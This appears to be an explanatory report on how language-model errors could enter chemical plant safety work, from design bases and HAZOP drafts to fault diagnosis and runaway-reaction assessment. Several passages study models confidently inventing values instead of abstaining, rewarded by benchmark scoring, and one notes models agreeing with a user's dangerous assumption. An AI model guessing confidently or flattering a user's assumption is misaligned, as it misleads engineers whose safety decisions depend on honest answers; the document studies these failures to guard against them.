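# Language model errors in chemical plant safety decisions, and where human review must sit

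## How a chemical plant decides what is safe, and where language models enter

Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at plants that handle hazardous materials. Engineers treat it separately from ordinary workplace safety, which deals with falls, burns and trapped fingers, because process accidents are rare and large and usually happen only when several things go wrong together. Much of the work consists of writing a series of documents, long before the plant starts up, that set the temperatures, pressures and quantities at which it may run and what must happen when it goes outside those limits.

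Since about 2023, some engineers have used large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to help read and write those documents. Developers have also begun to test the models as advisers to the people who run the plant. The models sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Whether such a statement can hurt anyone depends on where in the chain it appears and what comes after it.

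### From the laboratory to the operating procedure

In an invented but ordinary case, a company wants to make a resin ingredient by slowly feeding one liquid into another in a stirred steel reactor. The reaction gives off heat, and cold water in a jacket around the reactor carries it away. The company must decide how hot the reactor can safely run.

Deciding what is safe starts in a laboratory, where chemists run the reaction in a calorimeter, which measures the heat it releases. They then warm the finished mixture to find the temperature at which it begins to decompose. If the reaction works well at 80 °C and decomposition begins at 140 °C, the plant has a 60 °C margin against a runaway reaction, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment removes it, so temperature and reaction rate drive each other up.

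Process engineers enter the laboratory's numbers in the design basis, the record of conditions and assumptions that all later work relies on. Here it might list 80 °C as the normal temperature and 110 °C as the limit, along with the cooling the jacket must supply, the pressure the vessel must withstand and the size of its relief valve. The engineers draw the equipment, pipes, valves and instruments on a piping and instrumentation diagram, or P&ID. In later steps, people normally accept the laboratory's numbers without rechecking them, and nothing in the design basis shows that a number is wrong.

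Next, a team looks for ways the design could fail. The usual method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which the team examines each part of the plant for deviations such as "more temperature" or "no flow" and records their causes, consequences and safeguards. Alhadiyah, an engineer at Kuwait's Petrochemical Industries Co., describes a team of at least five people, including process engineers, operators and safety professionals, who start by reviewing the flow diagrams, P&IDs and safety data sheets. For the resin reactor, "more temperature" might come from a failed cooling pump, a feed valve stuck open, or a stopped stirrer, which lets unreacted liquid build up and then react all at once.

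The plant needs protection layers against each of these causes. These are independent barriers that can stop an accident sequence, such as an alarm with operator response, an automatic shutdown or a relief valve. Engineers often make rough estimates of how likely each layer is to fail. Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, the operator misses or mishandles the alarm one time in ten, and the automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred. The sequence then gets past both barriers about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

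That multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and an unnoticed error in the data used to design them can break that condition. If somebody had entered the decomposition temperature as 190 °C, engineers might have set the alarm at 130 °C and the shutdown at 150 °C. The alarm would then leave the operator very little time, and the shutdown would act after decomposition had begun. One wrong number, whoever or whatever supplied it, would have weakened two barriers that the calculation treats as independent, so the actual risk would be higher than the calculated one.

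Operating procedures turn the limits into instructions, such as starting the stirrer, confirming cooling flow and limiting the feed to a set number of kilograms a minute. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Safety in the Chemical Industry*, Sousa (2024), who works for the consultancy Accenture, estimates that a typical plant has around 5,000 pieces of equipment, each with dozens of procedure manuals. Sousa also cites an American Chemistry Council finding that inaccurate procedures were among the top two causes of process safety events in 2023.

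Plants change after they are built, and management of change is the formal review a plant makes before altering equipment, chemicals, conditions or procedures. For example, two years after start-up, a production manager might propose feeding the resin reactor 20% faster. This seemingly small change would produce more heat per minute than the engineers sized the cooling jacket for, so the review has to recheck the calorimetry, the HAZOP, the relief valve and the written procedure.

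### Normal control, alarms and the safety instrumented system

Once the reactor is running, normal control makes most of the adjustments automatically. In a proportional-integral loop, a controller compares the measured temperature with a target and moves the cooling valve based on the present error and the error accumulated so far. Larger plants add software that coordinates many such loops and looks for the most profitable conditions within the limits. According to *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, when a severe disturbance, worn equipment or a failed analyser breaks the assumptions behind this automation, the plant falls back on alarms, manual intervention by operators, or the safety instrumented system.

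An alarm only alerts a person that something needs doing. At 95 °C, say, a horn sounds in the control room, and the operator has a few minutes to work out why and to cut the feed or increase the cooling. The barrier is the alarm and the person together, and it is weakest when the plant is in the most trouble. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes alarm floods, in which many alarms go off in quick succession and overwhelm the operators, who must still interpret noisy, incomplete evidence and recover the plant safely.

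The safety instrumented system is a set of dedicated sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state, separate from normal control. At 105 °C it closes the feed valve, whatever the operator or the control computer is doing. Engineers call this automatic protective shutdown a trip. The system compares a measurement with a limit and acts, without diagnosing the problem. It can be trusted because it is simple and separate from normal control.

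*OperAItor* (2026), a test bed for AI agents in fault management, simulates a plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour. The plant has eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety instrumented functions, each a separate shutdown action. When no agent intervened, 18 of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, at a cost of $399,000 under the benchmark's assumed prices. Stopping is usually safe but expensive, so much of the commercial interest in AI for control rooms concerns the minutes between the alarm and the shutdown, when a good decision can save the batch.

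### What a language model is, and how it goes wrong

A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, and some can also read images and call software tools. According to an explanation of ChatGPT for chemical engineers from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2024), the model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A mechanism called attention weighs how relevant each token is to the others, and training on large amounts of text sets the numerical parameters that relate them. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the text so far. It does not look anything up unless somebody has connected it to documents or other software. Developers call a model an agent when it uses such tools to work through a task in repeated steps.

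A hallucination is a fluent, plausible model output that is false or unsupported by the evidence the model was given. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety*, written by a process-safety practitioner, uses the word for false statements and adds that, strictly speaking, this is not lying. Asked about the resin mixture, a model might give a decomposition temperature of 190 °C and cite a test report that does not exist. If the model had answered 140 °C without access to the test results, the number would be correct by luck but still unsupported, and an engineer could not rely on it.

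An omission is a hazard, cause or safeguard that the output should include but doesn't. Suppose a model drafts the HAZOP entry for "more temperature" and lists the failed pump and the stuck valve as causes, but not the stopped stirrer. Every line is true, so a reviewer who checks the draft line by line will find nothing wrong. Omissions therefore need a separate count.

Ordinary calculation errors are easier to catch because anyone who repeats the calculation will find them. In The Chemical Engineer's *Using AI*, a reader recalls asking ChatGPT, in its early days, for a formula used in the dairy industry to find the ratio of skimmed milk to cream. ChatGPT gave the correct formula but made mistakes when substituting values.

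Models' arithmetic has improved a good deal since then, and the remaining errors can be subtler. In *The Role of AI in Modern Process Safety*, the process-safety engineer Abdolhamidzadeh asked OpenAI's o3 model how fast methane would escape through a one-inch hole in a vessel at 200 psig. The model and a manual calculation both gave 1.27 kg/s, while PHAST, a specialist program for modelling releases, gave 1.12 kg/s. The textbook formula gives 1.27 kg/s if friction and narrowing of the jet don't reduce the flow. The model's arithmetic was therefore right, but that assumption is debatable. The higher figure is cautious when estimating the size of a gas cloud, but incautious when estimating how quickly a vent can relieve a vessel.

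### Where the models enter, and what is in use

In this chain, language models answer technical questions, draft hazard studies and procedures, explain faults, and propose or execute operating actions. Each of these uses affects the plant more directly than the one before it and leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

Surveys offer little evidence of how common any of this is. Industrial News' *AI adoption rises as process safety pressures deepen* reports that 42% of respondents to a survey by Sphera, which sells safety software, were using or planning to use AI. Chemical Engineering's *Survey results provide insights into process safety challenges in 2025* describes Sphera's 2025 sample as 300 senior process-safety professionals at large companies in six countries. Wolters Kluwer's *Evaluating AI adoption for EHS across US industries* (2026) draws on a larger American survey, of 1,053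 safety leaders and professionals, and places energy and chemicals among the leading adopters. Wolters Kluwer also sells such software, and its survey covers environment, health and safety work in general. Both surveys count AI of any kind, and Sphera's 42% includes respondents who were only planning to use it. Suppliers on a June 2026 panel, reported in Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026), placed the Middle East furthest ahead in industrial AI and described North American companies as more cautious, partly because earlier digital experiments had disappointed them.

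**Answering technical questions** is the most informal use and probably the most widespread, since an engineer needs only a chatbot. *Artificial Intelligence and Process Safety* reports that its author uses language models for research and writing and believes many colleagues do the same. No plant has to approve a deployment, so this use leaves few records. Abdolhamidzadeh warns that a model tends to agree with the user, so it may confirm a dangerous assumption contained in a question.

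In *Large Language Model Agent for User-Friendly Chemical Process Simulations*, Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) connected Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to a commercial process simulator, so that the model interpreted requests and the simulator solved the equations. They tested it on the separation of water and methanol and concluded that oversimplification and calculation errors still made expert oversight necessary. Digital Refining's *Honeywell unveils innovative AI assistant for industrial operators* (2025) reports the launch of a generative assistant that answers plain-language questions about plant performance. The launch shows that the product is for sale, but not how plants use it.

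**Drafting hazard studies and procedures** has drawn a lot of professional attention. AIChE's draft programme for its April 2026 process-safety congress devotes a whole session to generative AI for hazard analysis, including a talk called "AI Assisted HAZOPs - How Good Can They be?" The public evidence consists mostly of trials and demonstrations. In one trial, *Evaluating the Limitations of Generative AI in the Analysis of PHA Recommendations* (2025), generative AI had trouble accurately identifying trends in 800 recommendations from process hazard analyses, the family of studies that includes HAZOP, and putting those trends in context. Refining India (2025) featured an AI-assisted HAZOP of an acrylic resin plant belonging to a company invented for the demonstration. In Chemical Processing's *Can an AI copilot streamline HAZOPs*, a supplier describes its own language-model assistant. Research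 experiments have had poor results, with a low share of valid scenarios in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026). For procedures, Sousa proposes using language models to speed up maintenance of the manuals, but this is a consultancy's proposal, not a plant's experience. None of these is an operating company's account of drafting a hazard study with a model and then relying on it. Companies have little reason to publish such accounts, so actual use may well be more extensive than the public record shows.

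**Explaining faults** has the clearest documented deployment, although in a neighbouring industry. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant in operational use at two gas power plants. Fu and Gabriel both work for GE Vernova, whose control equipment the evaluated plant uses. After a trip, an engineer normally traces backwards through the control logic to find which conditions could have caused it, which can take hours. The assistant does this tracing with conventional software, using a map of the logic built from the control system's export file. The language model is used only to sort the engineer's question into one of eight types when simple rules cannot, and to explain the software's findings in words. The assistant can read plant data but cannot write to the controls.

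Fu and Gabriel arrived at this design after trying one that gave a model more to do. The earlier version had a model read the 6,979-page printout of the control logic. Only about half of the connections it extracted were correct, even though the individual pages had looked plausible enough to suggest that the method would work.

They also replayed a real trip from October 2025 involving a compressor bleed valve. The assistant showed that a mismatch between the valve's commanded and measured positions could have caused the shutdown. A separate tool examined archived readings, which showed that it had. The command fell from 100 to 40 while the measured position stayed near 97. Engineers can use the control logic to identify possible causes, but they need measurements to establish what happened. This was a single replay, and Fu and Gabriel have no data on whether the assistant makes operators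 faster or plants more reliable.

A pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, is closer to chemicals. It involves a unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes alarm guidance for more than 300 measurement points, compiled from past events, operator responses and P&IDs. The refinery's own experts checked and approved the guidance before operators received it, so the human review took place in an office rather than during an alarm flood. The guidance was still under evaluation in June 2026. The engineer who presented the project mentioned working with language models, but it is unclear which parts use them. Another part of the pilot predicts drops in steam pressure, and Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) reports that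 it gave an average of 12 minutes' warning on five occasions. That part uses machine learning on sensor data, which fails in different ways from a language model.

The same caution applies to product announcements. Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, from September 2026, describes four AI agents for finding and resolving plant faults. The agent that detects anomalies uses models of process measurements rather than language models.

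**Proposing or executing operating actions** attracts the boldest claims. Borouge, a petrochemical producer in Abu Dhabi, has run the most visible projects. Borouge (2025) announced a proof of concept with the automation supplier Yokogawa for an AI-driven control room at its Ruwais site. It ran a separate proof of concept with Honeywell in live production, according to the company statement in Zawya's *Borouge advances industry first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais facility*, which lists potential gains of up to 20% more efficiency and 20% less downtime. In June 2026 Honeywell (2026) launched the resulting platform, which makes recommendations and automated decisions, and said sales would begin in the third quarter. Neither Honeywell's announcement nor the Borouge statement in Zawya identifies the AI as a language model. They show that a large producer is willing to use AI near its control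 room, but not whether it would use a language model there.

The examples so far of language models choosing operating actions come from simulations. *OperAItor* put four models in charge of responding to faults in a virtual acetone plant. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026) describes the models' role in process engineering as mostly outside the control loop, in tuning controllers, explaining faults and planning offline. The AIChE programme lists a talk by George Kraus titled "AI As an IPL"; IPL usually stands for independent protection layer. To qualify as one, an AI system would have to fail independently of the control system whose sensors it reads, and of the documents engineers use to set the alarms and trips.

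## Why language models state false technical facts, and how far source documents help

A model that doesn't know the decomposition temperature of the resin mixture will often invent one instead of saying so, because both stages of its training can encourage guessing. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people find useful.

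### Text prediction and rare facts

During pretraining, a model improves by giving higher probability to the words that come next in its training text. This works well for anything with a pattern, such as grammar, spelling or the usual layout of a safety data sheet. The decomposition temperature of one particular mixture doesn't follow a pattern like these. The model learns that a number and "°C" belong in that place, and the rough range of such numbers, long before it has any basis for picking the right one.

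Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made this argument precise by comparing writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. They proved that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate in judging statements, when half the statements it judges are true and half are random false ones. The bound is tightest when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match real frequencies. Their example is a birthday, which has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. If nothing in the training text helps a model tell the right date from the others, it will produce wrong dates.

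For facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often. The result holds even if every sentence in the training text is true.

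Language models usually state the boiling point of a common solvent correctly because it appears often in their training data. They are less reliable on facts that appear rarely, and a company's calorimetry report normally isn't in the data at all, because it stays inside the company. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) makes the same point about piping and instrumentation diagrams (P&IDs), which are often confidential.

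Repetition in the training text does not always help, however. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later, peer-reviewed version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though real references usually appear in many places. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. An engineer should therefore be suspicious of any test report or clause of a standard that a model cites from memory. The training text also contains errors and stops at a fixed date, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* notes, so a model may confidently repeat a limit that has since changed.

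### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but the tests that developers use to compare models mostly discourage it. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

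They propose telling the model, in the question itself, what a mistake will cost. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the examiner wants. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying the expected score for answering by (1 − t) gives p − t, so answering raises the score on average only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75, and 9 points at 0.9. An engineer who wanted 99% confidence in a decomposition temperature before using it to set a trip would have to deduct 99 points for a wrong answer.

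Kalai and colleagues attached the scoring rule to 4,326 obscure factual questions and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have beaten them. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a prompt such as "this is safety-critical, answer only if certain".

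Human preferences add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, so training rewards a confident tone whether or not the model has any basis for it.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable, though their claims can be reconciled. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which rules out a model that answers everything correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can leave some questions unanswered.

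Models differ widely in how reliably they abstain when they don't know an answer, so a plant needs to consider the particular model it uses. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test of 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" as an answer. About a third of the answers treated the invented microbes as real. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 92%. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest rate, so abstaining reliably does not seem to require a large model.

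### What the errors look like in a plant

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) divides hallucinations into those that contradict the source document and those that add something it does not contain. A reviewer can find a contradiction by reading the source. An addition is harder to check because it may be true, and the reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out. The table lists more specific types, with invented examples from the resin reactor.

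| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No test exists, but the model gives a decomposition temperature of 190 °C | Asking for the test report |
| Wrong unit | The vessel's limit is 5 bar gauge, but the draft says 5 bar absolute, about 1 bar lower | Comparing the unit with the source |
| Condition valid for another substance | The model gives the figure for the pure ingredient, but the mixture contains a catalyst and decomposes at a lower temperature | Checking what the laboratory actually tested |
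| General knowledge overriding the document | The valve data sheet says the cooling valve closes when its air supply fails, but the draft says it opens, as cooling valves usually do | Reading the data sheet |
| Misread diagram | The draft puts the relief valve on the feed tank instead of the reactor | Tracing the line on the P&ID |
| Invented cause | The model blames a failed cooling pump while the flow meter shows normal flow | Looking at the plant's measurements |
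| Answers that change between runs | Three attempts give 140 °C, 155 °C and 190 °C | Asking again |

Even when given the right document, a language model may override it with general knowledge. PEX Network's *Researchers test accuracy of 10 LLMs for process modeling* reports an experiment in which researchers gave ten models descriptions of business processes, some with the steps reversed or shuffled. The models often gave the standard order anyway. Telling them to follow the source reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

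Those were office workflows, but chemical plants have many unusual arrangements that somebody chose for a reason. *All models are wrong, but some are useful*, an essay for process-safety practitioners, argues that models tend to smooth away odd or rare data. Its example is a safety bulletin about an explosion and fire at a refinery cooling tower, equipment that people tend to think of as low-hazard because it "only" handles water. The essay does not test whether models share that assumption, but they probably pick it up from text written by people who hold it.

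### Retrieval and its limits

Retrieval means fetching passages from chosen documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Usually, software cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The software converts the question in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the prompt.

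Source documents can supply a fact the model lacks. If a test report gives a temperature of 140 °C and the search finds the right page, the model can copy the number and cite the page, and an engineer can check it in a minute.

Closeness between vectors mostly reflects subject matter. Alimin and Schweidtmann asked several models for the set pressure of a relief valve and scored how similar each answer was to the reference answer, "6.0 bar". A correct but wordy answer scored 0.58, and a wordy answer with the wrong pressure scored about the same. They were grading answers, but retrieval commonly uses the same kind of score to choose passages.

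Suppose revision 3 of the reactor procedure sets a limit of 110 °C and revision 4 lowers it to 100 °C. The two passages differ by one number, so a similarity search has almost no basis for ranking the current one higher. The software needs to exclude superseded revisions before it searches, which means somebody has to keep the document register accurate. Even an accurate register can contain an outdated document if the plant changed and nobody revised the document.

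An accurate source passage may also not apply to the plant's current conditions. The laboratory may have tested fresh solvent, while the plant now recycles its solvent and impurities build up. The model quotes the report accurately, but 140 °C is too high for the mixture in the reactor. A reviewer who opens the report only to confirm the number will approve that temperature.

Tying a model to a fixed technical vocabulary has helped less. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Ontologies with Large Language Models for Enhanced Control Systems*, trained a small language model on an inspection manual from the US Food and Drug Administration, with labels from a standard list of process-equipment terms. The model's "hallucination rate" fell from 0.91 to 0.70, but this rate counts nouns missing from the list, so it doesn't measure whether a sentence is true. Only 9.5% of the improved model's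 answers matched the reference exactly.

### Which document has authority

Fu and Gabriel describe a power-plant assistant for which the same control logic was available from two sources. The team started with the printout that engineers routinely passed around, because they did not know that the control system's engineering software could export the logic directly as a file.

The model reported many false connections, mostly for reasons that a better model would not fix. About 65% of the pages were not diagrams, but the model extracted components from them anyway. Labels on the printout did not always match the names inside the controller. The model also read one page at a time, so it missed connections that ran from one page to the next.

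The model copied 75% of the equations exactly in a 100-page sample but only 36% across the whole document. Sometimes it dropped the "not" from a condition, which could turn "trip if the valve is not open" into "trip if the valve is open". A quick check of block names could easily have missed these errors, because 97% of the logic blocks the model listed were real.

The export states every block and connection explicitly, and conventional software loads it in under ten seconds. If the export and the printout conflict, the export takes precedence, because it comes from the system in which engineers write the logic, while the printout is only a picture of that logic. For P&IDs, Fu and Gabriel likewise recommend finding out which system produced a document, and whether that system can export the data, before asking a model to read the document.

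Which source is authoritative depends on the question. The export shows what the controller's program does, measurements show what happened on a particular day, and the design basis sets what the limit should be. Suppose the export for the resin reactor shows a trip at 150 °C and the design basis requires 105 °C. An assistant that always preferred the export would correctly report the controller's setting as 150 °C, but wouldn't tell the engineer that it conflicts with the design basis. For a safety limit, the assistant should show both values and leave the conflict for a person to resolve.

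The deployed assistant has other protections against using the wrong source. After a change to the control system, the plant builds a new graph from a new export instead of mixing old and new records. When a name is ambiguous, the software asks the user which one they mean, because a single block name can occur many times. RUNG_1, for example, occurs in more than 150 places in one controller. The software also declines questions outside the eight types it handles.

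Fixed software does the searching, though here too the team first tried giving a model more freedom. An earlier agent chose its own searches, made from 0 to 31 per question, and occasionally answered without looking anything up. On 40 questions, each run three times, the fixed version scored 94% for correctness and the agent 85%. This gap is weak evidence that the fixed version is more accurate, because another language model did the grading and all the questions came from templates built around one alarm. The difference in consistency is more convincing. The fixed version retrieved identical evidence every time, while the agent's retrieved evidence overlapped by only 0.61 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical.

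The model still writes the explanation, and it can get this wrong even when the evidence is right. In a published example, the assistant describes a signal named L14HT as a "high-temperature condition". However, 14 is the standard device code for an underspeed device, and the assistant describes the neighbouring signal, L14HS, as a speed condition. The assistant therefore probably invented the temperature label, although the rest of its answer is well sourced.

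### Reading a P&ID as a graph

Software can store a P&ID as a knowledge graph, in which each pump, valve or instrument is a point with its specifications attached and each pipe or signal is a link. A model can then follow the links as text instead of interpreting a picture. Alimin and Schweidtmann built ChatP&ID, which does this for drawings in DEXPI, a standard digital format. In September 2025 they tested it on one simple drawing with 19 questions, such as which valves to close to isolate a tank.

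GPT-5 averaged 0.94 out of 1 when it worked from a simplified graph, 0.89 from the raw drawing file and 0.76 from an image. On questions that required tracing a path through the plant, the score was 0.92 with the simplified graph and 0.67 with the image. An older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gave the wrong relief-valve pressure when reading the image.

Another language model rated each answer for correctness, completeness, relevance and coherence, and these scores are the average of those ratings, not the share of correct answers. The wrong relief-valve pressure earned only 0.2 for correctness but 0.6 for relevance, though an engineer sizing a vent would give it zero. Newer models may read images better, but the test image was unusually easy because it was sharp and much less crowded than a typical industrial drawing.

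Simplifying the graph involves a trade-off. When a question asked for several items, such as every valve and its specifications, GPT-5 scored 1.00 on the simplified graph and 0.75 on the complete one. For single values, it scored slightly higher on the complete graph, 0.95 against 0.91. Removing detail seems to help a model find information, but someone has to decide what to remove, and a small drain valve may be critical in a hazard study.

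Many plants cannot use the largest models because site rules forbid sending plant data outside. *Large Language Model hallucination mitigation in three industrial use cases* (2026) describes a shift from online to offline models in industrial projects. Small offline models need their source data supplied differently. In Alimin and Schweidtmann's tests, the open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.30 when it received the whole simplified graph and 0.72 when it received only the relevant parts, selected by a similarity search. GPT-5 scored higher with the whole graph (0.94) than with the selected parts (0.79). A plant that switches to a smaller model therefore has to retest the retrieval as well.

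Most industrial P&IDs are still PDFs or paper, so somebody has to convert them to a graph first, and that step can reintroduce misreadings. Even a perfect graph describes only the drawing. *All models are wrong, but some are useful* uses "paper plant" for the plant that exists in procedures and dashboards, as opposed to the one operators actually run. If a contractor replaced a valve and nobody updated the P&ID, the graph will give a wrong answer, even though that answer is precise and traceable to the drawing.

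### Calculation tools

A model connected to a calculator or process simulator can leave the arithmetic to software that does it reliably. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2025) say in their review, *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (since updated to September 2026), that in chemistry these specialist programs often deserve much of the credit given to the language model. One of their examples is Chemma, a language model adapted to chemistry. Working with optimisation software and human chemists, it helped find a suitable solvent and ligand for a previously unreported reaction within 15 laboratory runs, with a 67% yield. The laboratory would have exposed a bad suggestion within a run or two, but a wrong number in a design basis may go untested until the plant starts up.

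A tool can also return a wrong answer because its inputs are wrong. If a field accepts "5" alone, gauge and absolute pressure can still be confused, so the tool should reject any entry that lacks a unit or a pressure basis. Choosing the right equation is a separate problem. In Abdolhamidzadeh's methane example, better software running the same formula would have repeated the same debatable assumption.

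### When repeated answers disagree

A model's output can give some indication of how reliable it is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers they rate as 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Post-training can make calibration worse. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Chatbots have been through post-training, so the confidence they report to an engineer may be less well calibrated.

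A simpler check is to ask the model the same question several times. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that tend to vary arbitrarily from run to run. If three requests for a decomposition temperature return 140 °C, 155 °C and 190 °C, none of the answers is usable.

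Kalai and colleagues tested a basic version of this check. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. Their published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its correct answers fell from 49% to 42%. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% and correct ones from 71% to 61%. A plant should accept fewer correct answers in exchange for this reduction in wrong ones, though a developer trying to rank high on a leaderboard would not.

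Even so, about a quarter of the answers that GPT-5 still gave were wrong. In those cases the model had usually given the same false answer twice, or two false answers similar enough to pass as consistent. The questions were deliberately difficult trivia, so error rates in chemistry need to be measured separately, but there too a consistency check will miss errors that the model repeats. Alansari and Luqman likewise conclude that uncertainty checks often miss errors when the model is confident, and that consistency checks do poorly on subtle factual mistakes.

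Running a model several times can expose random errors, but not errors in its source documents. If retrieval supplies a superseded test report, the model will read the same wrong number from it every time. The power-plant assistant returns identical evidence on every run, so agreement between runs cannot reveal that the export is out of date. Checking the answer with a second model doesn't help if that model reads the same report.

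Looking for evidence against an answer can catch some of these consistent errors. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification for Preventing LLM Hallucinations in Process Control*, Galitsky and Rybalov (2026) study what they call process-control hallucinations, which are plausible diagnoses that conflict with physics, sensor data or plant behaviour. They treat these as failures of abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to its most likely cause. Their software uses formal logic to check whether a model's explanation is coherent, then generates rival explanations and tests whether any defeats it. It also gives more weight to the central statements in operator notes and alarm logs than to the supporting remarks.

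In the resin reactor, a model might blame a rising temperature on a failed cooling pump. But a failed pump should reduce the cooling flow, and the flow meter reads normal. A stopped stirrer could also explain the rise, and somebody can check this by looking for a drop in the stirrer motor's current. Galitsky and Rybalov report substantially fewer hallucinated explanations when explanations are checked against plant readings in this way. They used 500 scenarios, including restricted pumps, sticking valves, fouling and runaway reactions, and the gain was clearest where an attractive explanation contradicted the recorded trends. They assembled the scenarios themselves, so the size of the gain in a working plant is unknown. The method also depends on accurate instruments, because a flow meter stuck at its normal reading would rule out a failed pump even when the pump has failed.

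## How a wrong reaction condition can lead to a runaway reaction

A wrong number in a design basis causes damage only when somebody runs the plant by it. For a reaction that gives off heat, engineers can estimate the possible damage beforehand with a short calculation and a few laboratory measurements. The calculation also shows that one of the more dangerous errors a language model could make would look like cautious advice.

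### How hot the reactor gets when cooling fails

A runaway is possible because the rate of heat production can rise exponentially as the reaction mixture gets hotter, while the rate of heat loss from the reactor rises only linearly, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

To find the worst case, safety engineers assume that cooling has stopped and no heat escapes, and calculate how hot the mixture would get. They start with the adiabatic temperature rise, which is the increase if all the reactants reacted without losing any heat:

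ΔT = (heat of reaction × concentration) / heat capacity

Many plants feed one reactant slowly into the other, so that most of it reacts as it arrives. If the feed stops when the cooling fails, only the reactant that has built up in the vessel can still release heat. The highest temperature the intended reaction can then reach is

T = process temperature + unreacted fraction × ΔT

Stoessel (2020), in *Thermal Process Safety*, sorts processes into five criticality classes by comparing this peak with two limits. Prach and Zhao, in *Review on hazard classification methodology*, define the first, the technical limit, as either the boiling point in an open vessel or the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted maximum. The second is the decomposition limit, or TD24, the temperature at which a mixture that loses no heat takes 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition.

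| Class | Temperatures, from lowest to highest | What happens if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, peak, technical limit, decomposition limit | The mixture reaches neither limit |
| 2 | Process, peak, decomposition limit, technical limit | The mixture reaches neither limit, but with further heating it could decompose before it boils |
| 3 | Process, technical limit, peak, decomposition limit | The solvent boils, but the reaction cannot heat the mixture to the decomposition limit |
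| 4 | Process, technical limit, decomposition limit, peak | The solvent boils, and decomposition follows if boiling doesn't hold the temperature down |
| 5 | Process, decomposition limit, then the peak and the technical limit in either order | The mixture reaches the decomposition limit before it can boil |

Stoessel's scheme requires no special measures in classes 1 and 2, technical measures in classes 3 and 4, and a redesigned process or emergency measures in class 5. Summaries of the scheme can be wrong. Prach and Zhao describe class 5 as having a technical limit above the peak temperature, but in Stoessel's class 5 example the technical limit is 125 °C and the peak is 200 °C. A language model trained on both versions could repeat either.

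### When a cooler reactor is more dangerous

The figures in this example are illustrative and belong to no real reaction. The reaction releases 200 kJ per mole, the mixture contains 2 moles of reactant per kilogram, and its heat capacity is 2 kJ/(kg·K), so

ΔT = (200 × 2) / 2 = 200 K

The solvent boils at 120 °C, and the decomposition limit is 150 °C. The plant feeds the second reactant at 60 °C, where the reaction is fast enough that no more than 25% of it is ever unreacted. If cooling fails at the worst moment, the temperature peaks at 60 + 0.25 × 200 = 110 °C. That is below both limits, so the process is in class 1.

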